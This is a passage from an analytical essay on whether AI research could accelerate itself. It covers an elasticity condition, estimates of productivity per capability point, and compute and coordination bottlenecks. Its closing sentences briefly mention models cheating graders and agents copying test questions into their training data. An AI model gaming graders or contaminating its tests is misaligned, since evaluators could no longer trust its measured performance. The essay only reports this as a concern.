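Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI research would speed up by itself, with no growth in staff or chips. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let A be the efficiency of algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which researchers improve it, and C the capability of AI models. Progress accelerates by itself if:

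$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the effect of past progress on new progress. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because improvements get harder to find. The second is the loop through AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable models and those models find improvements faster. Suppose the first term is 0.5. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.6%, the loop adds 0.3. The total of 0.8 is below 1, so progress would slow unless the company added staff or chips. A shortage of chips for experiments weakens the loop further, because more capable agents would spend their time waiting for experiments to run.

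Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From companies' reports about their engineers, they estimate that the current figure is about 9% and rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and 9% may be too high. The index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so a 9% gain per point would more than triple annual productivity. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its research had not yet doubled in speed. Engineers' output has probably grown faster than research as a whole.

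More chips might not be enough either. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

Ho describes another form of the compute bottleneck. If many efficiency gains appear only as training runs grow, very fast progress may be hard without larger runs. Ho guesses that this limit will be strong, but does not rule out that automated researchers could overcome it, for example by finding methods that work much better with the same compute. He puts the chance of an extreme acceleration, in which software improves 100,000-fold in a year, at about 15%. He sees a possible exception for gains from data, since automated researchers might make fast progress just by building better RL environments. None of the agent studies described above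 tested this. The people who build environments were mainly concerned with writing graders that models cannot cheat, and agents that copy test questions into their own training data may not be good at that yet.
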